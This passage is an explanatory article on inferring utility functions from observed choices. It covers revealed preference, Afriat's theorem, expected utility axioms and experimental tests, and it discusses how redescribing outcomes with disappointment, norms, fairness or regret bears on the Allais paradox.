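# Inferring utility functions from choices when the outcomes an agent values are not the stated payoffs

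## What does it mean to recover a utility function from choices?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists, decision theorists and philosophers use these functions to predict what people will do, to judge whether a policy leaves them better off, and to define what makes a set of choices consistent. An observer works from a record of behaviour, such as purchases, bets and answers to "which of these would you rather have?" To recover a utility function from that record is to find a function that would have produced the same choices if the agent had been maximising it, whether or not the agent actually calculated anything.

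There may be no utility function that fits the choices, in which case they are not rationalisable, or there may be too many. Theorists call a utility function identified when the choices determine it uniquely, up to harmless changes of scale. Choices can pass every test of rationalisability and still fit very different utility functions.

### Choices from menus

The simplest record lists menus and what the agent picked from each. A menu is the set of options available in one choice. A choice function is a rule that gives the agent's pick from every menu. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) defines it so that the agent always picks at least one option and may pick several when they tie. A preference ranking generates the choice function if the agent picks from each menu exactly the options that no other option on the menu outranks.

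Suppose a diner picks fish from a menu of fish, steak and pasta. The pasta runs out, and the diner now picks steak. No fixed ranking of the three dishes fits both choices. The diner has violated contraction consistency, which Amartya Sen labelled property alpha. It requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it.

If the agent picks exactly one option from every possible menu, contraction consistency is enough to guarantee a ranking. Rank x above y whenever the agent picks x from {x, y}. This fails to be a ranking only if it contains a cycle. Suppose the agent picks x over y and y over z. From {x, y, z}, the agent can't pick y, because contraction consistency would then require it to pick y from {x, y}. It can't pick z, because it would then have to pick z from {y, z}. So it picks x, and by contraction consistency it also picks x from {x, z}.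 The ranking therefore has no cycles, and if there are finitely many options, the observer can number them from the bottom up and use the numbers as utilities.

If ties are possible, we need a slightly stronger condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, an agent who picks x and passes over y when both are available never picks y from a menu that contains x. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) point out in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* that the weak axiom implies contraction consistency only for agents who always choose something. Someone who picks x from a long menu, then chooses nothing when the menu is shortened but still contains x, satisfies the weak axiom but violates contraction consistency.

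Utilities of this kind are only ordinal, so the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for fish, steak and pasta represent the same preferences as 100, 2 and 1.

### Purchases and Afriat's theorem

Observers rarely see choices from every menu, but economists can observe purchases. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from them. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's consistency condition covered pairs of bundles, and Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains of comparisons in 1950. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, traces the later work through Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem to Hal Varian, who in 1982 gave the central condition its current name, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

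Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears, and write a bundle as (apples, pears). In the first week an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and the shopper buys (0,3) for 6. The same money would have bought (3,0), which costs 3, plus more fruit. If more fruit is better, (0,3) must have a higher utility than (3,0). In the second week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys (3,0) for 6 when (0,3) would have cost 3. By the same argument, (3,0) must have a higher utility than (0,3), so no increasing utility function over bundles fits both choices.

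Even this minimal test requires the observer to assume that more fruit is better. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, note that a constant utility function fits any purchases, since a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles may buy any of them. Without some restriction on preferences, utility maximisation has no testable content.

GARP generalises the two-week case. One bundle is revealed preferred to another if the agent bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly so if the other cost less. The axiom is that no chain of revealed preferences leads from a first bundle to a last one that is strictly revealed preferred to the first. Afriat's theorem is that, for a finite record of purchases, four statements are equivalent:

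1. Some preference ranking fits the record, on the assumption that every bundle has a better one close by (local non-satiation).
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one pair for each purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t, where p stands for the prices and x for the bundle bought.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the record.

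Choices must satisfy GARP for such a utility function to explain them, because utility cannot rise at some steps of a cycle, never fall, and end where it began. More surprisingly, satisfying GARP is also enough to guarantee that one exists, and it can always be chosen to be concave (roughly, to have diminishing returns). No finite list of purchases at fixed prices could therefore show that a shopper's utility function was not concave.

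The third statement is also a recipe. Change the second week so that the shopper spends the 6 on six pears, (0,6). That bundle was out of reach in the first week, so the contradiction is gone. Set the number for (0,3) to 0 and both λ's to 1. The inequalities then hold if the number for (0,6), call it v, is anywhere from 3 to 6. For any such v, the function

U(a, b) = min{a + 2b − 6, v + 2a + b − 6}

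fits both weeks exactly. But take the bundles (0,5) and (5,2), which the shopper never chose. With v = 3 their utilities are 2 and 3. With v = 6 they are 4 and 3. Two functions that agree perfectly with everything the shopper did therefore disagree about what the shopper wants. The example is not a freak: as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes, many different utility functions may be consistent with one finite dataset.

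More data help, but they do not by themselves guarantee that estimates converge on the agent's true preference. Chambers and colleagues consider an agent who always prefers the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, and an experimenter who asks only about pairs of fractions strictly between those limits. However many questions she asks, some continuous preference fits all the answers so far and yet ranks 0 above 1. Only the complete, infinite list of answers would rule out every such preference. The solution again requires an assumption from outside the data. If the experimenter can assume that the agent's preference respects some objective order, such as more money being better, then under further technical conditions her estimates converge on the true preference. The result for utility functions is weaker, since some carefully selected sequence of estimates converges but others may not.

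### Gambles and the size of a difference in utility

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern inferred more than an ordering from choices by using lotteries as the options. Their agent maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The observer first assigns utilities to two outcomes, such as 0 to £0 and 1 to £100. Any two numbers work if the better outcome gets the larger one. The observer then offers the agent a choice between £40 for certain and a ticket that pays £100 with probability p and otherwise nothing, and varies p. The agent takes the ticket when p is near 1, takes the £40 when p is near 0, and is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 0.6, the ticket's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so £40 also has a utility of 0.6. If the agent is indifferent at p = 0.85 when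 the certain sum is £70, then £70 has a utility of 0.85. The same method works for sums outside the original range. If the agent is indifferent between £100 for certain and an 80% chance of £200 (otherwise nothing), then £200 has a utility of 1/0.8, or 1.25.

Why is the result unique up to scale and zero point? Suppose that some other function v also represents the agent's choices by its expected value. The indifference at 0.6 then means that

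v(£40) = 0.6 v(£100) + 0.4 v(£0) = v(£0) + 0.6 [v(£100) − v(£0)].

The same holds for every other sum, with its own indifference probability in place of 0.6. So v is the original function multiplied by a positive constant, v(£100) − v(£0), plus another constant, v(£0). These constants are the two numbers that the observer was free to choose at the start. Squaring the utilities would preserve the diner's ranking of dishes, but it is not allowed here because it would give £40 a utility of 0.36 and leave the ticket at 0.6, even though the agent was indifferent between them.

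This works only if the agent's choices among lotteries meet three conditions. The agent must be able to rank all the lotteries without cycles, and there must always be a probability at which the agent switches (the axiom of continuity). The third condition is independence, which requires that for any lotteries L, M and N, the agent prefers L to M if and only if it prefers a mixture of L and N to a mixture of M and N in the same proportion. The usual argument for independence uses a coin toss. If tails brings N whatever the agent does, the choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then it is a choice between L and M.

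Independence lets the observer go from single sums to complicated gambles. Suppose a ticket gives an even chance of £40 or £70. By independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing the £40 with its equivalent, a 60% chance of £100, and the £70 with its equivalent, an 85% chance of £100. The ticket is then equivalent to a 72.5% chance of £100. This figure is a prediction, since the observer obtained the two utilities without asking about the mixed ticket. If the agent instead values the ticket the same as a 65% chance of £100, no utility function over money will fit. Such cases are well known. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) notes that no assignment of utilities to sums of money fits the pair of choices that many people make in a problem devised by Maurice Allais.

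### Savage and unknown probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the observer knows the probabilities. Leonard Savage dropped this assumption in 1954. In his framework, the agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The sure-thing principle is his counterpart of the independence axiom. It requires that an agent's preference between two acts not depend on the states in which they give the same outcome. For example, an agent might choose between two bets on a race between horses A, B and C. The first pays £100 if A wins and nothing if B wins. The second pays nothing if A wins and £90 if B wins. Both pay £20 if C wins. An agent who prefers the first bet must still prefer it if both bets pay £50 instead of £20 when C wins.

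Savage's construction recovers beliefs along with utilities. The observer offers the agent a choice between £100 if horse A wins and £100 if horse B wins. The prizes are the same, so an agent who prefers the bet on A must think A is more likely to win. To turn such comparisons into numerical probabilities, Savage assumed that the states can be divided as finely as one likes into events the agent treats as equally likely, such as the possible sequences in a long run of fair coin tosses. If the agent prefers £100 on A to £100 on any 30 out of 100 such events, but prefers £100 on any 31 of them to £100 on A, the agent's probability for A lies between 0.30 and 0.31. Finer divisions narrow the range. Once the observer knows the probabilities, they can find the utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Savage proved that choices satisfying all his axioms fix both the probabilities and,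 up to scale and zero point, the utilities. However, the probabilities are unique only if we assume that £100 is worth the same to the agent whichever horse wins.

### How well real choices fit

One slip in fifty choices is enough to fail a test of exact consistency. Experimenters therefore also report Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index, the largest fraction to which they can shrink every budget and still find the choices consistent. The shopper who bought (0,3) and then (3,0) scores 0.5, because the conflict lasts until the observer compares each chosen bundle only with bundles that cost at most half as much. A score of 0.95 means that the shopper wastes at most 5% of the budget through inconsistency.

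*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) applies these tests to 154 people, who each divided money between three assets 50 times. Each asset paid out in one of three states. One state had a known probability of one third, and the subjects knew only that the probabilities of the other two added up to two thirds. Twenty subjects, or 13.0%, satisfied GARP exactly. None fitted expected utility exactly, and 28.6% scored above 0.9 on the version of the index for expected utility. A companion experiment with 168 subjects who knew all three probabilities gave very similar scores for both GARP and expected utility, so not knowing the odds cannot be the main reason subjects failed the tests.

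The design also shows how choices can pass the general test and fail Savage's. Suppose a subject buys more of the asset with known odds than of the cheaper of the other two, even though the known asset costs more. An agent with a single set of probabilities would do this only if it gave the cheaper asset's state a probability below one third. Now the experimenter swaps the prices of the two uncertain assets, and the subject again buys more of the known asset than of the cheaper uncertain one. The other uncertain state must then also have a probability below one third, but the two probabilities must add up to two thirds, so no single set of probabilities fits both choices. The choices still satisfy GARP if neither bundle was affordable when the subject chose the other, and some utility function over whole bundles then fits them.

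The gap between maximising some utility function and maximising expected utility is just as clear in larger samples where the odds are known and even. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) analyses three surveys with 1,182, 1,119 and 1,423 participants, each of whom chose from 25 budgets. Many participants' choices were consistent with maximising some utility function, but only five of the 3,724 participants were consistent with risk-averse expected utility. Some who satisfied GARP perfectly still bought more of the more expensive of two assets that were equally likely to pay out, which someone who cares only about the probability of each payoff has no reason to do. But if the statistical test allows for some misperception of prices, it rejects expected utility for at most 30%, 11% and 21% of participants in the three samples, respectively. These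 rates are very sensitive to how much misperception the analyst chooses to allow.

Simple lotteries give better results than budgets. Dohmen and Gerasimou had 308 people choose from the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, with prizes of up to £24 or €24. Over the whole experiment, 26% chose as if maximising an ordinal utility function and 17% as if maximising expected utility. These figures count a change of choice between repetitions as a possible sign of indifference; if it is not counted that way, they fall to 11% and 10%. People also became more consistent with practice, even without feedback. Between the first round and the last, the share who violated contraction consistency fell from 62% to 33%, and the share who fitted expected utility within a round rose from 24% to 40%.

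Most of the misfit between expected utility theory and people's choices may come from something other than violations of independence, the axiom theorists have focused on most. In *Ever since Allais* (2021), Dembo, Quah and Kariv report that for most of their subjects, departures from independence were statistically significant but minor compared with failures to rank options consistently or to prefer plainly better gambles. On this evidence, a theory that drops only independence would leave the larger failures unexplained.

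It is also unclear what a consistency score measures. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two scores for each of 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain, one based on two years of purchases and the other on an experiment in which they divided money between risky accounts 22 times. The two scores were uncorrelated. Among 302 other customers, however, scores on three experimental tasks were moderately correlated. So a low score in the shop is poor evidence that someone chooses inconsistently in general. It may instead reflect the shop, or how the researchers described what people bought there.

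### Who draws up the list of outcomes

Chen and colleagues turned supermarket receipts into bundles of two goods by adding up each customer's monthly purchases into kilograms of meat and kilograms of vegetables. Chicken for a family party and pork for an ordinary supper went into the same total. Some such step is unavoidable, and the receipts don't determine which one to take. In Echenique's survey, the theorist starts by specifying a space of things to be consumed, and the same vector of numbers can represent quantities of fruit, money in different states of the world, or money at different dates, depending on how one interprets the word "good".

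Every method described above requires the observer to assume that certain options or outcomes are the same before any choice can count as evidence about utility. The test of the diner's choices assumes that fish is the same option before and after the pasta runs out. The fruit shopper violates GARP only if three pears in the first week are the same thing as three pears in the second. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's observer treats a certain £40 and £40 won on a ticket that might have paid £70 as one outcome with one utility, and Savage's observer does the same with £100 when A wins and £100 when B wins. These assumptions may be sensible, but an agent who distinguishes between things the observer treats as the same may look inconsistent even though its wants are stable.

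## What goes wrong when the recorded payoffs are not what the agent values?

An agent can care about something the observer has not recorded and still look consistent for a while. Suppose she values each extra unit of money equally but hates getting less than she expected. Whenever a gamble pays less than its expected payoff (the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities), her utility falls by an extra 0.4 for each unit of the shortfall. Sure amounts can't fall short, so they carry no such loss.

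Offer her a chance p of 100, and otherwise nothing. The expected payoff is 100p. If she wins, there is no shortfall. If she loses, which happens with probability 1 − p, she is 100p short and the loss costs her 0.4 × 100p. The sure amount she finds equally good is therefore

100p − (1 − p) × 0.4 × 100p = 100p(1 − 0.4(1 − p)).

This comes to 40 when p is 0.5 and to 17.5 when p is 0.25.

An observer who takes money to be the outcome applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. He sets u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, and infers that u(40) = 0.5 and u(17.5) = 0.25. He can do this for every value of p without contradiction, but that is weak evidence for his assumption, because each new gamble comes with a new sure amount whose utility he is free to set. The method would fit any agent whose sure amounts rise with p. His utility curve flattens as the sums get larger, so he concludes that money has diminishing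 marginal value for her.

He then uses the curve to predict what an even chance of 40 or nothing is worth to her. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is the utility of 17.5 on his curve, so he predicts 17.5. It is actually worth 16. The expected payoff is 20, and half the time she ends up 20 short, which is as bad for her as losing 8 and lowers the gamble's value by 4 on average. If he had started with gambles on 40 instead of 100, he would have put 16, not 17.5, halfway in utility between nothing and 40, so no single utility function over money fits both sets of choices.

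She violates the independence axiom. She is indifferent between 40 for certain and an even chance of 100. Mixing each option half and half with getting nothing turns the first into an even chance of 40 and the second into a 25% chance of 100. Independence requires her to be indifferent between these as well, but she values them at 16 and 17.5.

A wrong list of outcomes can fit one set of choices perfectly and fail to predict the next. It can also mislead an observer who never asks about another gamble. Going from 40 to 100 is worth one and a half times as much to her as going from nothing to 40, but the curve he inferred values the two steps equally. Anyone who used that curve to divide sure sums of money between her and other people would divide them wrongly. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the general point that someone might value every penny as much as the one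 before and still avoid risk.

The observer's mistake was to treat "nothing" as one outcome. She distinguishes between nothing when she is 50 short of the expected payoff, nothing when she is 25 short and nothing when she is 20 short. On a scale where sure money is worth its face value, these have utilities of −20, −10 and −8. Expected utility then gives the right answer for all three gambles:

- an even chance of 100: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−20) = 40
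- a 25% chance of 100: 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × (−10) = 17.5
- an even chance of 40: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−8) = 16

This is a redescription, which replaces the recorded outcomes with others, usually finer ones, so that choices that violated an axiom no longer do. "Nothing, 50 short of the expected payoff" is an enlarged outcome, a payoff together with a further feature. The agent's rule is a simple version of one David Bell proposed to model disappointment. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses Bell's proposal as one way to develop such redescriptions.

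### Cake and tea

The same mistake can occur without any gambles. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms.

A diner has first pick from a plate of cake. Offered a small, a medium and a large piece, she takes the medium one. Offered only the small and the medium pieces, she takes the small one. This violates contraction consistency because she chose the medium piece from the longer menu but passes it over on the shorter one, where it is still available. No ranking of the three pieces fits both choices. Her behaviour makes sense, though, if she thinks it rude to take the largest piece and so always takes the second-largest.

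Baccelli and Mongin describe two ways to remove the violation. The first is to include what she leaves for the other person in the description of each option. The medium piece then becomes "medium for me, small for the other" on the shorter menu and "medium for me, small or large for the other" on the longer one. These are different options, so contraction consistency no longer requires her to treat them alike. The second is to describe the pieces by rank, so that she takes the next-to-largest piece both times.

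Baccelli and Mongin hold that under either description the menus no longer overlap and contraction consistency no longer applies. That seems wrong when slices are described by rank. The menu {next-to-largest, largest} is contained in {smallest, next-to-largest, largest}, and the diner satisfies the condition by choosing the next-to-largest slice from both. But ranks leave out the size of the slices, so a diner who would accept a small slice but not a crumb will violate the condition again.

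The two descriptions also lead to different predictions. If the host says that nobody else is coming and the leftover cake will be thrown away, a diner who cares about what the other person gets no longer has a reason to leave the largest piece, while one who cares only about a piece's rank in size will still take the second-largest.

The diner's choices can also be explained without redescribing the pieces of cake. In a model by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, which Baccelli and Mongin apply to the diner, a norm first rules out some of the options on each menu and the agent then chooses from the rest. If the norm rules out the largest piece, the longer menu leaves the small and medium pieces, and the shorter menu leaves only the small one. A preference for more cake then explains both choices. An observer who wants to know how much she likes cake but ignores the norm can't recover a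 utility function that rises with size, even though she may have one.

In Sen's other example, an acquaintance invites a woman to tea, and she prefers going to staying away. The acquaintance then offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, and she stays away. Staying away was also an option on the shorter menu, but she didn't choose it there, so she has violated contraction consistency too. The obvious redescription treats "tea when tea is the only offer" and "tea when cocaine is also on offer" as different outcomes.

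Here the longer menu gives the agent news about her host, which the cake plate did not. Bossert has modelled the guest's choice as one under uncertainty, and Baccelli and Mongin set out how it works. On the shorter menu, accepting tea might mean tea in a house where people take cocaine or tea in a house where they don't. On the longer menu, only the house with cocaine remains possible. Suppose that she ranks her options in this order:

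1. tea in a house without cocaine
2. staying away
3. tea in a house with cocaine
4. taking cocaine

Suppose too that tea in a house she knows nothing about ranks above staying away. Then one stable ranking produces both choices.

If the guest's choices reverse only because she learns about her host from the menu, the reversal should disappear when she already knows her host's habits. She should then refuse even the plain invitation to tea. The diner would behave the same way even if she learned in advance what was on the plate. An observer who adds "the menu" to the outcomes in both cases will fit the original choices but miss the different effects of advance information.

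### A treat for one of two children

The standard example about fairness comes from *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989). A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it directly to either. The example follows an earlier one in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967), which Diamond used against John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism.

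To compare her options state by state, suppose that she tosses the coin whatever she decides, if only for fun.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Chance for Abbie | Chance for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abbie | Abbie gets it | Abbie gets it | 1 | 0 |
| Give it to Ben | Ben gets it | Ben gets it | 0 | 1 |
| Let the coin decide | Abbie gets it | Ben gets it | ½ | ½ |

Unlike the diner and the guest, the mother has a consistent ranking of her options, with the coin toss on top and the two gifts tied below it, so her choices would pass a test of contraction consistency. The problem arises when the observer treats the toss as a mixture of the two gifts. If each gift has a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and she should be indifferent between tossing and choosing a gift directly. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* the mother slightly prefers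 giving the treat to Ben, but this doesn't explain why she prefers the toss, since an average of two numbers can't be higher than both.

She therefore violates independence. Mixing "Abbie gets it" half and half with "Ben gets it" produces the coin toss, while mixing "Ben gets it" with itself produces "Ben gets it". Since she doesn't prefer Abbie getting the treat to Ben getting it, independence requires that she not prefer the toss to Ben getting it. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* uses a condition called State Dominance, under which two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state. The first two columns of outcomes in the table show that she violates this as well.

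One way to redescribe the outcomes is to include how the child was chosen. "Abbie gets the treat because her mother picked her" might have a utility of 1, and "Abbie gets the treat by a fair toss" a utility of 1.2, with the same figures for Ben. Tossing the coin then has an expected utility of 1.2, which is higher than the utility of 1 from picking either child.

Bradley and Stefánsson look instead at the chances in the last two columns. They suggest that chances have diminishing marginal value, so a 50% chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as the treat. For instance, if a chance q is worth √q to each child, the coin toss has a total value of about 1.41, while a direct gift has a value of 1. They leave open whether we should include the chances in the outcomes or give up State Dominance.

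A weighted coin could help distinguish the two explanations. If the coin gives Ben a 75% chance and Abbie a 25% chance, its value under the square-root rule is about 1.37, so the mother should still much prefer it to a direct gift. If she values only a fair procedure, she may see no advantage in it over a direct gift.

What the observer predicts after the toss also depends on how the outcomes are listed. Suppose the coin lands heads. The mother still has the treat and two children, so if the observer lists outcomes only by who gets the treat, she faces the same three options as before. The observer will then predict that she tosses again and again. But a mother who wanted each child to have a chance has no reason to toss again, because Ben has already had his. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore argue that a preference for fair chances need not lead people to abandon their own plans.

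*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out a problem with this redescription. To measure the utility of "Abbie gets the treat without a lottery", von Neumann's method would have the observer offer it as a prize in a lottery, which is impossible. Similarly, nobody can offer the gambler who hates shortfalls "nothing, 50 short of the expected payoff" as a sure thing, because if she is sure to get nothing, her expected payoff is also nothing. The utility of −20 for that outcome came from knowing her rule, and the observer could not have found it by offering her the outcome on its own. Enlarging the outcomes can make choices fit the axioms again, but it also rules out some of the choices the observer would have used to measure utility.

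### What observers leave out

The observer can get some idea of what he has missed from which axiom the choices violate. If the missing feature changes with the menu, as it does for the diner and the guest, there may be no ranking that fits the choices. If the feature belongs to each gamble regardless of what else is on offer, as the shortfall does, a ranking still fits the choices, but expected utility does not.

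Leaving out other people's payoffs can even make sensible choices look contradictory. Suppose someone picks 5 over 6, and later picks 6 over 5. An observer who records only her own money sees her make opposite choices from the same menu. But the first choice may have been between 5 each for her and another person and 6 for her alone, and the second between 5 each and 6 each. Her choices make sense once the observer records what both people get.

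An observer who sees only fair tosses and direct gifts can't tell whether the mother values the procedure or the chances it creates, since tossing a coin instead of handing over the treat changes both. The weighted coin helps separate them because it changes the chances while still leaving the decision to a coin.

Baccelli and Mongin distinguish disappointment, which compares a result with what the same option would have given in other states, from regret, which compares it with what another option would have given in the same state. Someone who turns down a sure 40 for an even chance of 100, and loses, may feel both. She may be disappointed to get 50 less than the gamble's expected payoff, and regret getting 40 less than the sure amount. If the sure amount had been 10, her disappointment would be the same but her regret would be smaller. Regret therefore makes an outcome depend on the other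 options available as well as on the gamble chosen, and an observer who leaves it out may find that the choices fit neither expected utility nor any consistent ranking of the options.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that social scientists generally assign utility only to material goods, because they can then derive results such as the law of demand, which says roughly that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Some economists add one further term to this utility, such as anticipated regret. The textbook argues that this doesn't generalise well, and instead allows outcomes to include anything the agent cares about. The observer must then decide which redescriptions of the outcomes are acceptable.

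## Does adding regret or disappointment to the outcomes explain the Allais choices?

In 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices, and no utility function over money can fit how many people make them. A popular reply is that the observer has left regret out of the outcomes.

Suppose an urn holds balls numbered 1 to 100, and a single draw decides what every option pays, in millions of French francs.

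| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, 100 option | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First pair, 500 option | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second pair, 100 option | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second pair, 500 option | 500 | 0 | 0 |

In the Allais pattern, the agent takes the 100 option from the first pair and the 500 option from the second. Many people don't choose this way. Laciana and Weber (2008), in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes*, cite an experiment in which 46 of 180 farmers showed the pattern.

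To see why no utility function over money fits, suppose that one does. The first choice then means that

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) + 0.89 u(100).

Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0). The second choice means that

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100), which contradicts the first result. This contradiction arises whatever the shape of u, so diminishing marginal value can't explain the choices.

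The pattern also violates the sure-thing principle. The two options in each pair pay the same on balls 12–100, and the pairs differ only in that common payoff.

Allais stated the problem with probabilities rather than balls, so the relevant axiom is independence. Suppose a ticket pays 500 with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. The 500 option in the first pair is an 11% chance of this ticket and an 89% chance of 100. In the second pair, it is an 11% chance of the ticket and an 89% chance of nothing. By independence, someone who takes the 100 option from the first pair prefers 100 for certain to the ticket, and someone who takes the 500 option from the second prefers the ticket. The distinction between independence and the sure-thing principle matters a great deal for regret, but Mongin notes in *The Allais paradox* that Allais and his opponents often confused the two.

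Mongin also argues that Allais was describing what a rational person might choose, and that only later did economists treat the problem mainly as evidence about what people do. One of Allais's reasons for thinking the choices could be rational was that the 1% chance of nothing is the only chance of nothing in the first pair, whereas in the second it is added to an 89% chance of nothing and hardly matters. If that is a good reason, it may be a mistake to treat the two zeros on ball 11 as the same outcome.

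### A zero with regret

The usual redescription distinguishes getting 0 in the first pair from getting 0 in the second. Someone who takes the 500 option in the first pair and draws ball 11 gets 0 after giving up a certain 100, and she will regret it. If she draws the same ball in the second pair, she can tell herself that she would probably have got nothing anyway. So the observer records "0 with regret" in the first pair and "0 without regret" in the second.

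Let u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.3. Without regret, the 500 option has the higher expected utility in both pairs, by 1.02 to 1 in the first and 0.13 to 0.11 in the second. Now let w be the utility of "0 with regret". The expected utility of the 500 option in the first pair becomes 0.13 + 0.89 + 0.01w, which is below 1 if w is less than −2. The second pair is unchanged, so the Allais choices then maximise expected utility. The regret has to be severe, though, because it must lower her utility by more than twice as much as going from nothing to 100 would raise it.

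Baccelli and Mongin object that this redescription is incomplete. If one of balls 1–10 is drawn, an agent who took the 100 option misses out on 500, and she may regret that too. The redescription leaves this regret out of both pairs. Its treatment of ball 11 is also suspicious, because in both pairs the agent gets nothing when the other option would have paid 100, so her regret should be the same in both.

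### Regret when one ball settles both options

A theory of regret has to compare, in every choice, what the agent gets with what she could have had. David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) suggests that expected utility appears to fail because money alone does not fully describe the outcomes. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. In their version, receiving a when the other option would have paid b is worth u(a) + R(u(a) − u(b)), where R is negative for regret and positive for rejoicing. The agent maximises the average of this sum, which is an expected utility over outcomes that include both a and b.

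To compare options A and B, subtract B's value from A's in each state. The difference depends only on d = u(a) − u(b), and we can write it as Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d). The agent chooses A over B when

Σ pₛ Q(u(aₛ) − u(bₛ)) > 0,

where pₛ is the probability of state s. Swapping the options reverses the sign, so Q(−d) = −Q(d). If Q is a straight line, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. Loomes and Sugden's agents instead give large differences more than proportional weight.

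A convenient function with this property is Q(d) = d|d|, which squares each difference and keeps its sign. It makes small differences count for less than they probably should, but it keeps the arithmetic short. With the same utilities as before, the first pair gives the 100 option these scores:

- balls 1–10: 0.10 × Q(1 − 1.3) = 0.10 × (−0.09) = −0.009
- ball 11: 0.01 × Q(1 − 0) = 0.01 × 1 = +0.010
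- balls 12–100: 0.89 × Q(0) = 0

The total is +0.001, so she takes the 100 option. In the second pair, the payoffs on balls 1–11 are the same as in the first, and the two options again pay equal amounts on the rest. The total is therefore still +0.001, and she takes the 100 option again. Regret has changed her choice in the first pair, consistent with the reply, but it has also changed her choice in the second.

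Gollier (2016), *Aversion to risk of regret and preference for positively skewed risks*, uses a different form of regret, in which utility in each state depends on the payoff received and the best payoff any option on the menu would have given in that state. On balls 12–100, both options in the first pair give "100 when the best was 100", and both in the second give "0 when the best was 0". These outcomes add the same amount to both options in a pair, whatever their utilities. The enlarged outcomes on balls 1–11 are the same in both pairs, so no utility function of this kind can produce the Allais pattern when the same ball determines both options' payoffs.

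The same is true of Savage's minimax regret rule, under which the agent picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Baccelli and Mongin show that the table of regrets is identical for the two pairs. With the utilities above, the largest regret is 0.3 for the 100 option and 1 for the 500 option, so the agent takes the 100 option in both pairs.

Gollier finds that regret also fails to explain why people become especially cautious when a near-certain gain carries a small chance of nothing. He considers agents who dislike payoffs that do not rise and fall with the best forgone payoff, and separates this from their ordinary dislike of risky payoffs. This attitude favours a gamble over a sure sum with the same average, because the gamble tends to pay well when the best available payoff is high, while the sure sum never varies. It helps explain why people bet on long shots. To explain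 the caution, Gollier adds a taste for elation, which comes from comparing the payoff with the worst one forgone.

### Regret when each option has its own draw

Allais specified only the chances of each payoff, so the two options need not depend on the same ball. If each option has its own urn, the first pair's score stays at +0.001, because the sure 100 is the same whichever ball is drawn. The second pair now has four possible combinations of payoffs.

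| 100 option pays | 500 option pays | Probability | Q | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 0.11 × 0.10 = 0.011 | −0.09 | −0.00099 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.11 × 0.90 = 0.099 | +1 | +0.099 |
| 0 | 500 | 0.89 × 0.10 = 0.089 | −1.69 | −0.15041 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.89 × 0.90 = 0.801 | 0 | 0 |

The total is about −0.052. She now takes the 500 option and shows the Allais pattern.

This explanation differs from the one in the usual reply because she can still end up with a zero she regrets. The chance that the 500 option pays nothing when the 100 option would have paid has risen from 1% to 9.9%. But there is now also an 8.9% chance that the 100 option pays nothing while the other urn pays 500, which could never happen with a single ball. She hates the thought of that enough to take the 500 option.

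Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, work out what Q must look like for this to happen. In the present example, their calculation amounts to

second score = first score − 0.089 × [Q(1.3) − Q(1) − Q(0.3)].

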